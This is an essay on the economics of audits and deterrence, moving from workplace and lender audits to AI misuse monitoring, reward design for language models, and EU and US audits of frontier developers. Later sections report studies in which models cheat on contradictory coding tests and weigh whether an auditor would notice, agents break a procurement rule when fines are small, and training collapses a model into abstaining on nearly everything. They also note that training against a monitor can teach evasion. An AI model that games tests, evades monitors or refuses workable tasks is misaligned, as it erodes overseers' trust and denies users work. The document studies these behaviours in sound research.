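Both rules are vulnerable to bad data. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US research and advocacy group, argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA's inspectors to many fully compliant firms while missing dangerous ones whose injury rates are low because they report inaccurately or have been lucky so far. It suggests also using warning signs such as financial trouble and violations of other regulations, though only as a hypothesis to test. A ranking by predicted injuries would also miss dangerous firms if the model learned from false reports.

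The estimates also cover only the workplaces that OSHA inspected. If other employers improve safety because they heard about a nearby inspection, the true benefit is larger. But employers outside the target group may become less careful if they learn that inspectors visit only certain kinds of workplace. A rule that looks best based on injuries at inspected workplaces may therefore deter less than one that leaves every employer with some risk of a visit.

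### Running the same experiments on software

Much of this evidence depends on outcomes that researchers could observe without relying on the auditor's judgement. In Gujarat they could test the air and water themselves, and in the United States they could count injuries whether or not an inspector had visited. No instrument can show whether an AI user intended to commit fraud. A company usually learns this from a review, so it would need additional audits to measure the effect of its existing ones.

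Suppose the company from the worked example repeated the Gujarat experiment by doubling the audit rate for a random group of accounts. If the share of violators fell by a tenth, as it did in Gujarat, the company's rate would drop from 1% to 0.9%. Even if it knew exactly which accounts were violators, the company would need about 148,000 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it relied on reviewers who recognise 70% of violators and wrongly convict 2% of compliant customers, the measured violation rates would be 2.68% and 2.61%. It would then need nearly 900,000 reviewed accounts in each group, because most of the apparent violations would be false.

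The auditor experiment would be much easier to repeat. A company can use hidden test cases to compare reviewers who answer to the product team with reviewers assigned and paid by an independent office. If independence raised the detection rate from 25% to 58%, about 30 simulated violations in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, provided that each case went to a different reviewer. The test would show whether reviewers report what they see, but not whether they can recognise a kind of violation that nobody thought to simulate, or whether real users respond to better reviews as the factories did.

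Targeting audits by harm is also harder for AI systems than for workplaces. OSHA can count injuries at a workplace before and after a visit, but victims of AI-assisted fraud may never learn which account produced the messages they received. A company could start with outcomes that other organisations record, such as confirmed payment fraud or infected computers, and match them to accounts where possible. Its data would be best for harms that leave such records, so a lack of complaints about other uses would not be evidence that they are safe.

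## Violators who adapt to the detector

In the worked example, the monitor flagged 80% of violators because none of them tried to avoid it. Suppose customers now learn, at no cost to themselves, to misuse their accounts in ways the monitor flags only 20% of the time. The true-flag rate t falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the deterrence condition becomes 0.139·a1 + 0.541·a0 ≥ g/S.

If the company keeps auditing 45% of flags, violating raises a customer's chance of conviction by only 6 percentage points, instead of 25. Auditing every flag would raise it by 14, so at g/S = 0.25 the company must also audit about 21% of unflagged accounts. The review load rises from 2.2% to about 24%, or from 224 accounts to 2,449, and wrongful closures rise from four or five to about 49. The monitor is still worth having, because random audits without it would take 3,676 reviews. If evasion leaves t above about 36%,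 auditing every flag is enough and the load is at most 5%.

Evasion usually has drawbacks for the violator, such as taking extra time or making the fraud less profitable. The company then needs to deter both customers who violate openly and customers who accept these drawbacks to evade the detector.

| Cost of evasion, as a share of the gain | a1 | a0 | Accounts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.21 | 2,449 |
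| 25% | 1 | 0.09 | 1,352 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0 | 450 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0 | 225 |

If evasion uses up half of the gain, the company needs less than a fifth of the reviews it needs when evasion uses up none of it. Once evasion uses up about three quarters of the gain, the original policy works again. A company that can't stop evasion may therefore still avoid most of the reviews by making evasion use up more of the gain.

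Evasion that also misleads the reviewers is much worse. If the detection rate d fell from 70% to 30% along with the drop in t, the company would have to review 87% of all accounts. If d fell below 27%, no audit rate would deter violations.

Random audits of unflagged accounts can reveal that violators have started to evade the monitor, but reviewers' mistakes may hide the change. If 1% of customers violated, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts would contain about eight violators. With one reviewer per account, six of them would be convicted, but so would about 20 compliant customers. If a second reviewer had to confirm each conviction and made independent mistakes, there would be about four correct convictions and probably no wrongful ones.

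### Violations that return in a new form

Jin and colleagues study a firm that adapts after a regulator catches it. In their inspection game, the regulator commits to a detection technology and the firm decides whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the modified violation. Because sanctions are limited, the game has three equilibria, which they call full compliance, harm until recognition, and persistent redesign.

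A calculation much simpler than their model shows how these three outcomes can arise. Suppose a harmful practice earns a firm €10,000 a week, the sanction is €30,000 and a redesign costs €20,000. If the regulator detects the practice with probability p each week, the firm expects to earn €10,000/p before the next sanction. Redesigning is profitable if these earnings exceed the €50,000 combined cost of the redesign and the next sanction, which happens when p is below 20%. Starting the practice is profitable if the earnings exceed the €30,000 sanction, so the firm complies once p is above 33%.

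| Weekly chance of detection | What the firm does | Weeks of harm in a year | Sanctions in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Redesigns after every sanction | 52 | 2.6 |
| 10% | Redesigns after every sanction | 52 | 5.2 |
| 19% | Redesigns after every sanction | 52 | 9.9 |
| 25% | Stops after the first sanction | 4 | 1 |
| 35% | Complies | 0 | 0 |

Improving detection from 5% to 19% nearly quadruples the regulator's cases without preventing any harm. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. In their game, better AI monitoring can move the firm from persistent redesign to harm until recognition, but only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. A regulator that sees no improvement from a small increase in investment therefore can't conclude that a larger one would fail. But the small increase may be wasted if the regulator can't afford to reach the threshold.

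The firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper, and Jin and colleagues find that the regulator must then invest more to deter redesign. In the example, halving the redesign cost to €10,000 raises the threshold from 20% to 25%. If redesign were free, the threshold would be 33%, the same as for full compliance, and no detection rate would lead the firm to violate until its first sanction and then stop.

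False flags make the threshold harder to reach when people have to review the flags. Suppose the monitor has a 30% chance of flagging the practice in any week but also raises 200 false flags, and reviewers have time for only 100 cases. They examine about half of the flags, so even if they recognise every violation they see, p is only about 15% and the firm keeps redesigning. The regulator could double p by doubling the monitor's chance of flagging the practice without adding false flags, or by halving the number of false flags so that reviewers could examine all of them. But if doubling the monitor's sensitivity raised the number of false flags to 600, p would fall to 10%. The example fits Jin and colleagues' conclusion that false flags matter as much as detection when reviewers are scarce.

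Reviewers who can't keep up also have to decide which flags to leave unreviewed. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model software that scores each task for risk and a manager who decides which tasks to send to human experts. Every task sent to the experts delays the tasks behind it, so a review causes more total delay when the backlog is longer. The best policy is to send only riskier tasks when the queue is long, and to send more tasks when the software becomes less reliable, for instance because of adversarial activity. A wave of evasion makes the software less reliable and lengthens the queue, so it gives the manager reasons both to send more tasks and to send fewer. Wang and Rachev identify a limit beyond which no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly.

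In this model, the people who create the tasks don't react to the queue. If violators can tell when reviewers are busy, a threshold that rises with the backlog makes busy periods the safest time to violate. A company could protect itself by reserving some reviews for randomly chosen cases, however long the queue is.

### A separate audit rate for each claim

Someone who can't fake one thing may be able to fake another. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti illustrate this with a lender that scores applicants on their income, a credential and the assets they report. Applicants can earn more or overstate their income, they can earn the credential but not forge it, and they can overstate their assets. A loan is worth 1 to the applicant and being caught is worth −1, so the stakes, defined as the difference between them, are 2.

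| What the applicant does | Cost without audits | Expected cost if the lender catches 5% of fakes | Expected cost if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earns the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inflates income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstates assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

An applicant who overstates their assets when the audit rate is 5% earns the credential instead when the rate is 40%, even though the scoring rule and the cost of faking are the same.

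A lender deters faking when the chance of catching a fake, multiplied by the stakes, is at least as large as the applicant's gain from faking. That gain is what the applicant saves over the cheapest honest route, and it is 0.3 for income and 0.4 for assets. The lender therefore needs to catch only 15% of inflated incomes and 20% of overstated assets. If it met the target for assets but still caught only 5% of inflated incomes, applicants would inflate their incomes.

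The worked example fixed the gain g, but the lender can change it. If the credential cost 0.4 to earn instead of 0.6, the lender would have to catch only 5% of inflated incomes and 10% of overstated assets. But if its scoring rule gave assets twice as much weight, an applicant would need to fake only half as much, and the lender would have to catch 25% of overstated assets. An AI company could similarly reduce the gain from evading its monitor by offering security researchers a vetted account for work that looks like an attack. Audits lead applicants who can't afford any honest route to give up rather than improve.

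If the lender doesn't know these gains, it has to learn them by trying different audit rates, because it never finds out what a deterred applicant would otherwise have done. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that how much it loses while learning depends on how the gains are distributed. With one claim to audit and gains that vary smoothly across applicants, the total loss from imperfect audit rates can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of applicants. If gains cluster at particular values, it may grow with the two-thirds power. Ignoring constants, a million applicants would mean a loss of 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

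### How much faking to tolerate

Even a lender that knows everyone's gain may not want to deter everybody. Suppose its audits are accurate, and 1,000 applicants would each gain 0.4 by faking, with stakes spread evenly between 1 and 5. Each deterred applicant is worth €1,000 to the lender, and each percentage point added to the audit rate costs €25,000 because the lender also has to check honest applicants.

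| Audit rate | Applicants deterred | Value of deterrence | Cost of audits | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | €250,000 | €250,000 | €0 |
| 20% | 750 | €750,000 | €500,000 | €250,000 |
| 30% | 917 | €917,000 | €750,000 | €167,000 |
| 40% | 1,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €0 |

A 20% audit rate deters everyone whose stakes are at least 2. Doubling the rate would deter the remaining 250 applicants, but would cost twice as much as deterring them is worth. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the best single audit rate typically leaves some people undeterred, so continued faking is not evidence that the audits have failed. At an AI company, the undeterred would probably be people with disposable accounts.

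Wrongful convictions are another reason to stop. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also consider a simpler case with only two kinds of applicant: qualified applicants, who don't need to fake anything, and unqualified ones, who can be approved only by faking. The audits catch fakers but also wrongly convict some qualified applicants. For example, suppose half of the applicants are qualified, a loan is worth 1, faking costs 0.2, the stakes are 5, and a qualified applicant is a quarter as likely as a faker to be convicted.

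| Chance of catching a faker | What applicants do | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | All the unqualified fake | 50% |
| 10% | All the unqualified fake | 54% |
| 16% | Nobody fakes | 98% |
| 50% | Nobody fakes | 94% |
| 80% | Nobody fakes | 90% |
| Above 80% | Qualified applicants stop applying | 50% |

The best audit intensity is 16%, the lowest one that stops the faking. Above 80%, qualified applicants would rather go without the loan than risk a false accusation. The jump at 16% is sharp because all unqualified applicants are identical. In a simulation with more varied applicants, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti still find that welfare is highest at an intermediate intensity. The firm's optimum is somewhat higher because the firm doesn't bear the harm of false accusations.

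The firm and a social planner disagree even more if they can also choose the penalty. Many combinations of detection and penalty deter faking equally well, but the firm prefers few audits and the most severe penalty available, as in Becker's argument. A planner who thinks the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty prefers milder penalties and more audits.

To show the difference, we keep the same mix of applicants and the same gain from faking, but assume that the harm of a false accusation grows with the square of the stakes, which can't exceed 10. The amounts below are for 10,000 applicants, in units of the value of one correct decision.

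| | Firm's choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | 10 | 4 |
| Chance of catching a faker | 8% | 20% |
| Qualified applicants wrongly accused | 100 | 250 |
| Harm to each of them | 12.5 | 2 |
| Total harm to them | 1,250 | 500 |
| Audit costs and wrongful rejections | 200 | 500 |
| Total cost to society | 1,450 | 1,000 |

The planner wrongly accuses more people but does each of them much less harm. If faking became a quarter more profitable, the planner would raise the chance of catching a faker to 25% and leave the penalty unchanged. The best penalty depends on the harm it does to the wrongly accused and on the cost of audits, not on how much fakers gain.

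### Regular, random and suspicion-driven audits

Firms that report repeatedly to an auditor can also adapt to the audit dates. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a platform that reports one figure, such as an error rate, every six months for six years. When the auditor audits a period, it learns the true figure and objects if the reported one differs by more than the 95% margin of error. The platform can exaggerate every report by five percentage points, exaggerate only in periods without an audit, or exaggerate while basing its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000.

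The table shows how many reports pass, on average, before the auditor objects.

| Audit policy | Exaggerates every report | Exaggerates only between audits | Exaggerates and shrinks the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never detected | Never detected |
| Every third report | 2.0 | Never detected | Never detected |
| Four random dates, published in advance | 1.3 | Never detected | Never detected |
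| Four random dates, kept secret | 1.3 | 2.1, if the platform guesses the dates | Not tested |
| Two fixed dates, then every report after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never detected | Never detected |
| Every third report, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | Never detected | 2.0 |

A platform can defeat regular audits by reporting honestly only on audit dates. Random dates don't help if the auditor publishes them in advance. In all 30 simulated runs with secret dates, the auditor caught a platform that tried to guess them.

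Suspicion-driven audits work well against a careless platform. After the first suspicious gap, the auditor checks every later report, so four exaggerated reports escape an audit, compared with eight under regular audits. A careful platform reports honestly on the two fixed dates and never arouses suspicion, so it can exaggerate the other ten reports. Against such a platform, this policy is worse than regular audits. An auditor who wants to follow up on suspicion should therefore choose the initial dates at random and keep them secret.

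None of these schedules deals with a platform that reports a smaller sample. Cutting the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 widens the margin of error from about three percentage points to ten, so an exaggeration of five points could pass for chance variation. The suspicion-driven auditor notices the gap and increases its audits from two to eight, but still can't object to any of the reports. Requiring at least 500 cases solves the problem, although it also penalises honest platforms with fewer than 500 cases to report.

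More audits also create more opportunities for false alarms. If each audit has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest platform has almost a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in four independent audits. The auditor can compensate by applying a stricter test, but will then take longer to catch some exaggerations. For a platform that reports the best of five estimates, Burnat and Davidson find that a stricter test under regular audits delays detection from 2.7 reports to 4.2.

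The simulated platforms follow fixed strategies and have no profits or penalties, so the benchmark can't show which strategy a real platform would choose or how much the audits would deter it. But the deterrence condition suggests why secret audit dates matter. With four secret dates among twelve reports, each report has a one-in-three chance of an audit, so a penalty of three times the gain from one exaggerated report is enough to deter exaggeration if auditors recognise every case. If the platform knows the dates, no penalty can deter exaggeration in periods without an audit. Known dates matter less if auditors can examine earlier periods, as tax auditors do, and the platform can't alter its records.

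### Giving violators a reason to come forward

Random timing can also be the best policy when the audited party can hide a problem from the audit. Volkswagen, for example, developed software to evade emissions tests instead of installing effective but more expensive equipment. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) models a firm in which a problem arises at an unpredictable moment that only the firm observes. The firm can report the problem, quietly fix it, or pay to make audits less likely to find it. The auditor announces in advance when it will audit and how much the firm must pay if it reports a problem or an audit finds one.

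Wang and colleagues prove that the auditor should always make prompt reporting the firm's best option. When a firm reports a problem, the auditor charges it less than the full cost of the repair and covers the rest. If hiding the problem works perfectly, the firm's payment can never exceed the cost of hiding it, or the firm would hide it instead. This follows an observation by Malik (1990) that severe penalties can encourage evasion.

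The best policy then runs in cycles. For a fixed time after each audit, the auditor stops auditing, and the price of reporting a problem rises at the interest rate, so the firm gains nothing by waiting. When the price reaches the cost of evasion, it stops rising and random audits begin. Their rate is just high enough for the risk of the maximum penalty to offset what the firm would save by delaying its report. If an audit finds nothing, a new cycle begins.

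In one of the paper's examples, evasion costs 5, the maximum penalty is 10 and an audit costs 2. A firm that reports a problem just after an audit pays about 1.4. The charge for reporting rises to 5 over the next 1.25 units of time, and the next audit comes on average one unit after that. Evasion would make these audits useless, but they still deter a firm that has neither reported nor hidden its problem. Since every firm reports promptly, the auditor never collects the maximum penalty.

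A fixed audit schedule is best only if evasion is expensive or ineffective enough and the repair costs at least as much as the maximum penalty. The auditor can then ignore the firm's ability to evade.

When audits become more effective, the auditor can end up auditing more or less often. In a numerical example, Wang and colleagues vary the chance that an audit finds a problem the firm has tried to hide. As this chance rises from zero, the auditor at first audits more often, because audits become a better substitute for generous terms on reporting. Beyond some point it audits less often, because each audit is a stronger threat. The auditor's total cost falls throughout.

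Some organisations already combine audits with leniency for those who come forward. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, and the clothing company Levi's helps suppliers that disclose a problem but drops those that hide one. Leniency is easiest to justify when the problem arises by accident, as it does in the model. If a fraudster could avoid most of the penalty by confessing, fraud would become more attractive.

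### What to announce and what to keep secret

An auditor can announce some parts of its policy and keep others secret, but keeping the audit rate secret can waste audits, because deterrence depends on what people believe the rate is. If the company in the worked example audited 45% of flags but customers thought it audited 30%, they would expect violating to raise their chance of conviction by only 17 percentage points, and would violate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that people don't overestimate a hidden rate, so they conclude that hiding the rate can't deter more than announcing it at the same cost. If people do overestimate it, secrecy could deter them at lower cost until enough violators escape conviction.

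The monitor is different, because customers who know what triggers a flag can avoid it. If publishing those details reduced t from 0.8 to 0.2, the company would need about 2,200 more reviews per period. Keeping them secret is therefore valuable, and the IRS hides most of its selection methods partly for this reason. But secrecy also makes it harder for customers to contest a wrong flag, and it may not last, since violators can learn from which of their accounts the company closes.

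The rules people must follow should normally be public, but clear rules can make it easier to stay barely within them. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms that learn by trial and error which behaviour is profitable and copy successful competitors. When the rules changed from ambiguous to machine-readable, the share of firms just inside the legal limit rose from 37% to 41%, and harm to consumers rose by about 15%. The simulation makes the rules clearer and enforcement more predictable at the same time, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes. The firms' payoffs are also assumed rather than estimated from a real industry.

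In the same simulation, a regulator reduced harm by about 12% without increasing its expected number of audits. It updated its rules over time, randomly varied the margin it used to choose whom to audit, and intervened when a firm's conduct appeared to cause harm. Nearly all the improvement disappeared without the checks for harm, while removing the random margin made little difference. Raising the audit probability from 12% to 16% without either measure also achieved little. Checking for harm helps because a firm that has learned to satisfy the letter of a rule may still cause harm that a regulator can observe, though this works less well for misuse whose victims are hard to trace.

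An auditor can announce its audit rate and still keep the choice of cases unpredictable. Blocki and colleagues compare this to encryption, where only the key has to stay secret. Here the key is the draw that selects the cases or dates. But if the draw is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor audits as often as it promised. Wang and colleagues suggest tying each day's decision to a public number that nobody can predict, such as the decimal places of a stock index when trading opens. To audit on 5% of days, for example, an auditor could act whenever the first two decimals are between 00 and 04. Anyone could then check that the auditor had kept its promise, but the audited firm would learn the date at the same moment as the auditor, so inspectors would have to arrive before the firm could hide anything.

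## An experiment with a language model as the audited party

A firm decides to redesign a violation, but a language model can adapt to an auditor through training, in which developers adjust the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Agarwal and colleagues apply the economics of deterrence to this process. In their system, a language model called the solver answers a question or abstains. A second model, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a more expensive check. A controller sets the rewards that both models receive in training. Their experiment aims to deter hallucination, which they define as giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

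### Whose rewards determine what

In the basic game, every check reveals the truth. The solver receives r_A unless a check finds its answer misaligned, in which case it receives the lower amount r_M. A misaligned answer also brings a benefit Ω, which stands for whatever ordinary training rewards in a persuasive but wrong answer. In the terms of the deterrence condition, Ω is the gain g and r_A − r_M is the penalty S. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for a false alarm and pays r_audit for every check. The equilibrium is:

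share of aligned answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The share of aligned answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, because it has to leave the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking. The audit rate depends only on the solver's rewards for the same reason. Suppose Ω is 0.5, the solver's penalty is 2, and the auditor earns 1 for a catch and loses 0.5 for a false alarm and 0.1 for each check.

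| Change | Aligned answers | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% |
| Double the solver's penalty | 60% | 12.5% |
| Double the auditor's reward for a catch | 76% | 25% |
| Double the auditor's loss from a false alarm | 45% | 25% |

A harsher penalty for the solver reduces auditing but not misalignment, as in Tsebelis's game between drivers and police. A harsher penalty for the auditor's false alarms increases misalignment, because auditing is then worthwhile only if more of the solver's answers are misaligned.

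Agarwal and colleagues also consider a solver that makes accidental errors. If one answer in five turns out the opposite of what the solver aimed for, the audit rate has to be two thirds higher, because a penalty that depends partly on luck gives the solver less reason to aim for aligned answers.

### Why the rewards change during training

As in other inspection games, it isn't an equilibrium for every answer to be aligned and no audits to be necessary, though developers would like that outcome. Models that adjust step by step may also cycle around the mixed equilibrium instead of settling at it.

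Because the models change gradually, Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards during training to keep the solver aligned and audits rare, a state that would not last by itself. They judge rewards by the behaviour that follows instead of relying on the formula, partly because people in laboratory inspection games respond to penalties more than the formula predicts.

Another solution is to commit to some audits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending a judge every flagged answer and a random share of unflagged ones. The random share would be chosen after the auditor has decided, without either model's knowledge. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward, so an auditor could no longer hide the solver's errors by never flagging anything. But with a 5% random share and a judge that detects 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers,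 random review alone would deter misalignment only if the penalty were at least 25 times the gain. The coding experiment did not test this scheme.

### The coding experiment

The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then either abstained or wrote one test that the solver's program should fail but a correct one would pass. Every problem came with its own tests, so the researchers could tell which programs were wrong. They trained the models on 3,609 problems and evaluated them on 200 others.

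In each of 80 rounds, the controller picked one of eight sets of rewards. The solver then trained for 75 steps and the auditor for another 75, and the controller scored the pair on held-out problems. A correct program that the auditor left alone scored 1, a wrong program that the auditor caught 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a wrong program that the auditor missed −1. The controller favoured sets that had recently led to high scores but kept trying the others.

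The three main baselines trained either the solver alone or both models with fixed rewards. The table shows what the solver earned for each outcome and how often it gave a wrong answer at the end of training.

| Training | Correct | Wrong, caught | Wrong, not caught | Abstention | Wrong answers, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed binary rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
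| Both models, fixed default rewards | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 1 | −1.8 to −0.4 | −0.55 to 0.35 | 0.1 to 0.55 | 28.6% |
| Solver only, paid to abstain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0% |

The reported 52% reduction in hallucinations is the drop from 59.8%, the lowest rate among the three main baselines, to 28.6%. The 32% reduction comes from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming contest problems. On 400 of these problems, the solver trained with changing rewards answered 56.75% incorrectly, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed binary rewards.

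The last row of the table shows a side experiment in which the solver received a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It abstained on 97.5% of the held-out problems and on all 400 LiveCodeBench problems, so it hardly ever hallucinated but was useless. The main solver-only baseline, which received no reward for abstaining, did not collapse this way.

The changing rewards taught the solver when to abstain but did not make it much better at programming. When the researchers prevented it from abstaining, it failed on 85% of LiveCodeBench problems, about the same as the untrained model. On problems where it would normally have abstained, 99% of its forced answers were wrong on LiveCodeBench and 86% were wrong on the held-out problems. If its other answers stayed the same, the solver missed about five correct answers per 100 held-out problems by abstaining, and less than one per 100 on LiveCodeBench.

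On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards was right more often when it answered than the other solvers, but it solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with binary rewards. It abstained so often that it also scored lower than the untrained model on the developers' own scale. A company that only wants as many working programs as possible would therefore prefer binary rewards, but one that has to find and repair every wrong program might prefer changing rewards.

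### What the baselines leave open

The baselines gave the solver little reason to abstain. Under the solver-only and binary rewards, a wrong program earned the same as an abstention, so the solver lost nothing by guessing. The default rewards penalised a wrong program if the auditor caught it, but in a check midway through training, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time. A wrong program that the auditor missed earned 0.1, the same as an abstention.

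Agarwal and colleagues attribute the auditor's collapse to its weak incentive to keep checking once correct programs became common. Their theory predicts this problem, but about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong at the end, so the auditor still had many errors to find. Another possible reason is that, under the default rewards, the auditor lost two points for an invalid test but none for abstaining when a program was wrong.

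It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. Over 80 rounds it picked each set of rewards eight to 11 times, almost as if it were rotating through them, and its final estimates of their value were nearly identical. The benefit may have come from varying the rewards, or from their average level, which rewarded abstaining more and undetected errors less than the default did. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the controller with a random choice of rewards and with fixed rewards set at the average. They also ran each method only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

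A fixed penalty can achieve a similar effect without an auditor. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained another small model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, 11.4% of its answers were wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25% and lowered the share of correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems.

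Both experiments used tasks where a computer can easily check every answer. Developers can therefore penalise every error and don't need an auditor to choose which answers to examine. An auditor is more useful for tasks that only an expert can judge, and neither experiment included any.

### When a penalty is a training update

In Becker's theory, people compare the gain from an offence with the penalty they expect. A solver can be deterred without making this comparison. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if training makes that behaviour more likely. If wrong answers lead to penalties, training makes similar answers less likely, whether or not the model ever reasons about an auditor.

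Training can also produce a habit that earns less reward than the alternatives. The solver that collapsed into abstention earned about 0.1 per problem, although answering every problem would probably have earned at least 0.3. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven attempts fail and one response abstains, the abstention is reinforced even though its reward is small. That may be how abstention spread to problems the solver could have solved. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar collapse on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. The model they had trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle under the penalty of 20, while a model that always abstains scores zero. A trained model can therefore stop answering altogether under a penalty that would make a rational party careful.

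Announcing a penalty to a model is much less reliable than training the model with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a correct one. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

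Models sometimes respond to announced penalties, but not always as intended. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models as purchasing assistants. An environmental rule required them to use a certified supplier, which cost at least $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when told only that the rule was mandatory. It complied 34% of the time when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and always complied when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash always complied, with or without the $2,400 fine.

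Gemini's choices fit the deterrence condition, since a small chance of a $2,400 fine doesn't outweigh a certain saving of $2,400. But the company would pay the fine, so the model was weighing the company's costs rather than its own. Some models also responded to examples. In a version of the test with a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when Okamoto and colleagues mentioned that another company had been fined.

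An audit warning also affects only some models. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass every test only by breaking a rule. In half of the runs, they told the model that a human auditor would review every change. The planned analysis of five models found no reliable effect. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without the warning and 75% with it, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed, and two Claude models never cheated. Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the warning and 26 of 60 with it.

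In 35% of the runs with cheating, the model's reasoning included whether a grader or auditor would notice. Some models do reason about detection, even though deterrence through training doesn't require it. But the notice mentioned no penalty, and a clearer rule reduced cheating more. When Ozer and Nti stated that the written instructions took priority over the tests, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Some of the earlier cheating may have reflected uncertainty about which instruction mattered more.

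### How far the comparison with firms goes

The comparison with firms holds for the basic incentives. The auditor's errors weaken deterrence for a model as they do for a firm. An auditor that gains nothing from checking, whether an employee or another model, will tend to stop.

A credible threat can deter a firm from a violation that nobody has ever committed, but training can penalise only what a model does during training, so it can't penalise violations too rare to occur there. The model no longer changes once training ends, so cancelling audits then doesn't by itself make violations more likely, whereas a firm that noticed the change would be more likely to commit them. Audits during use still matter because they find errors and provide cases for the next round of training.

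Developers also have more control over the penalty than a regulator does, because no statute or limit on wealth caps it, and they can change the gain as well. But false convictions can do a different kind of harm by training the model to avoid legitimate work. *HACKTRACE* (2026) reports experiments that penalised a coding model according to a detector's suspicion that it had cheated. With one detector, when every suspicion score was penalised, honest, successful solutions stood at 6.2% late in training. When only scores above 0.5 were penalised, the figure was 17.1%, though about 5% of solutions that passed the tests were then cheats.

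Training changes the model itself, whereas a fine only makes a violation more expensive, and the change is sometimes not what developers intend. For example, training against a monitor can teach a model to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour it is meant to detect.

People also disagree more broadly about whether incentives are the right place to start. In *alignment as equilibrium design*, a post about their paper, Agarwal and colleagues argue that debates about human values can obscure a more fundamental technical problem, which economics can help to solve. A commenter objected that if nobody can establish the right answer, developers need good behaviour that they can't check, so they have to think about how training generalises, or about a model's "moral character". Random review can help when checks are possible but expensive, though it can't penalise an error that no reviewer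 would recognise.

The coding experiment also didn't test deliberate violations. A solver that writes a wrong program may be unable to write a correct one, and the researchers assumed the benefit Ω rather than measuring it. Ozer and Nti's tasks come closer, since in 97% of the runs with cheating the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the instructions, but they did not penalise the cheating. Developers could combine the two designs by training a model on such tasks, penalising it only when a random review found cheating, and varying the review rate. They could then see whether cheating falls at roughly the rate that the deterrence condition predicts, and whether it stays low on tasks that nobody reviews.

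## Audits of frontier AI developers under EU and US state law

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, review their users' accounts, and new laws now subject the developers themselves to review. The European Union mostly waits for signs of trouble before examining a developer, while Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whether or not there are such signs.

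### From an expert alert to a fine in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce their models' risks to society and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to help the Office (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

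The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or belongs under the stricter rules for models with systemic risk, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, to issue an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to launch further measures or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the answer arrives.

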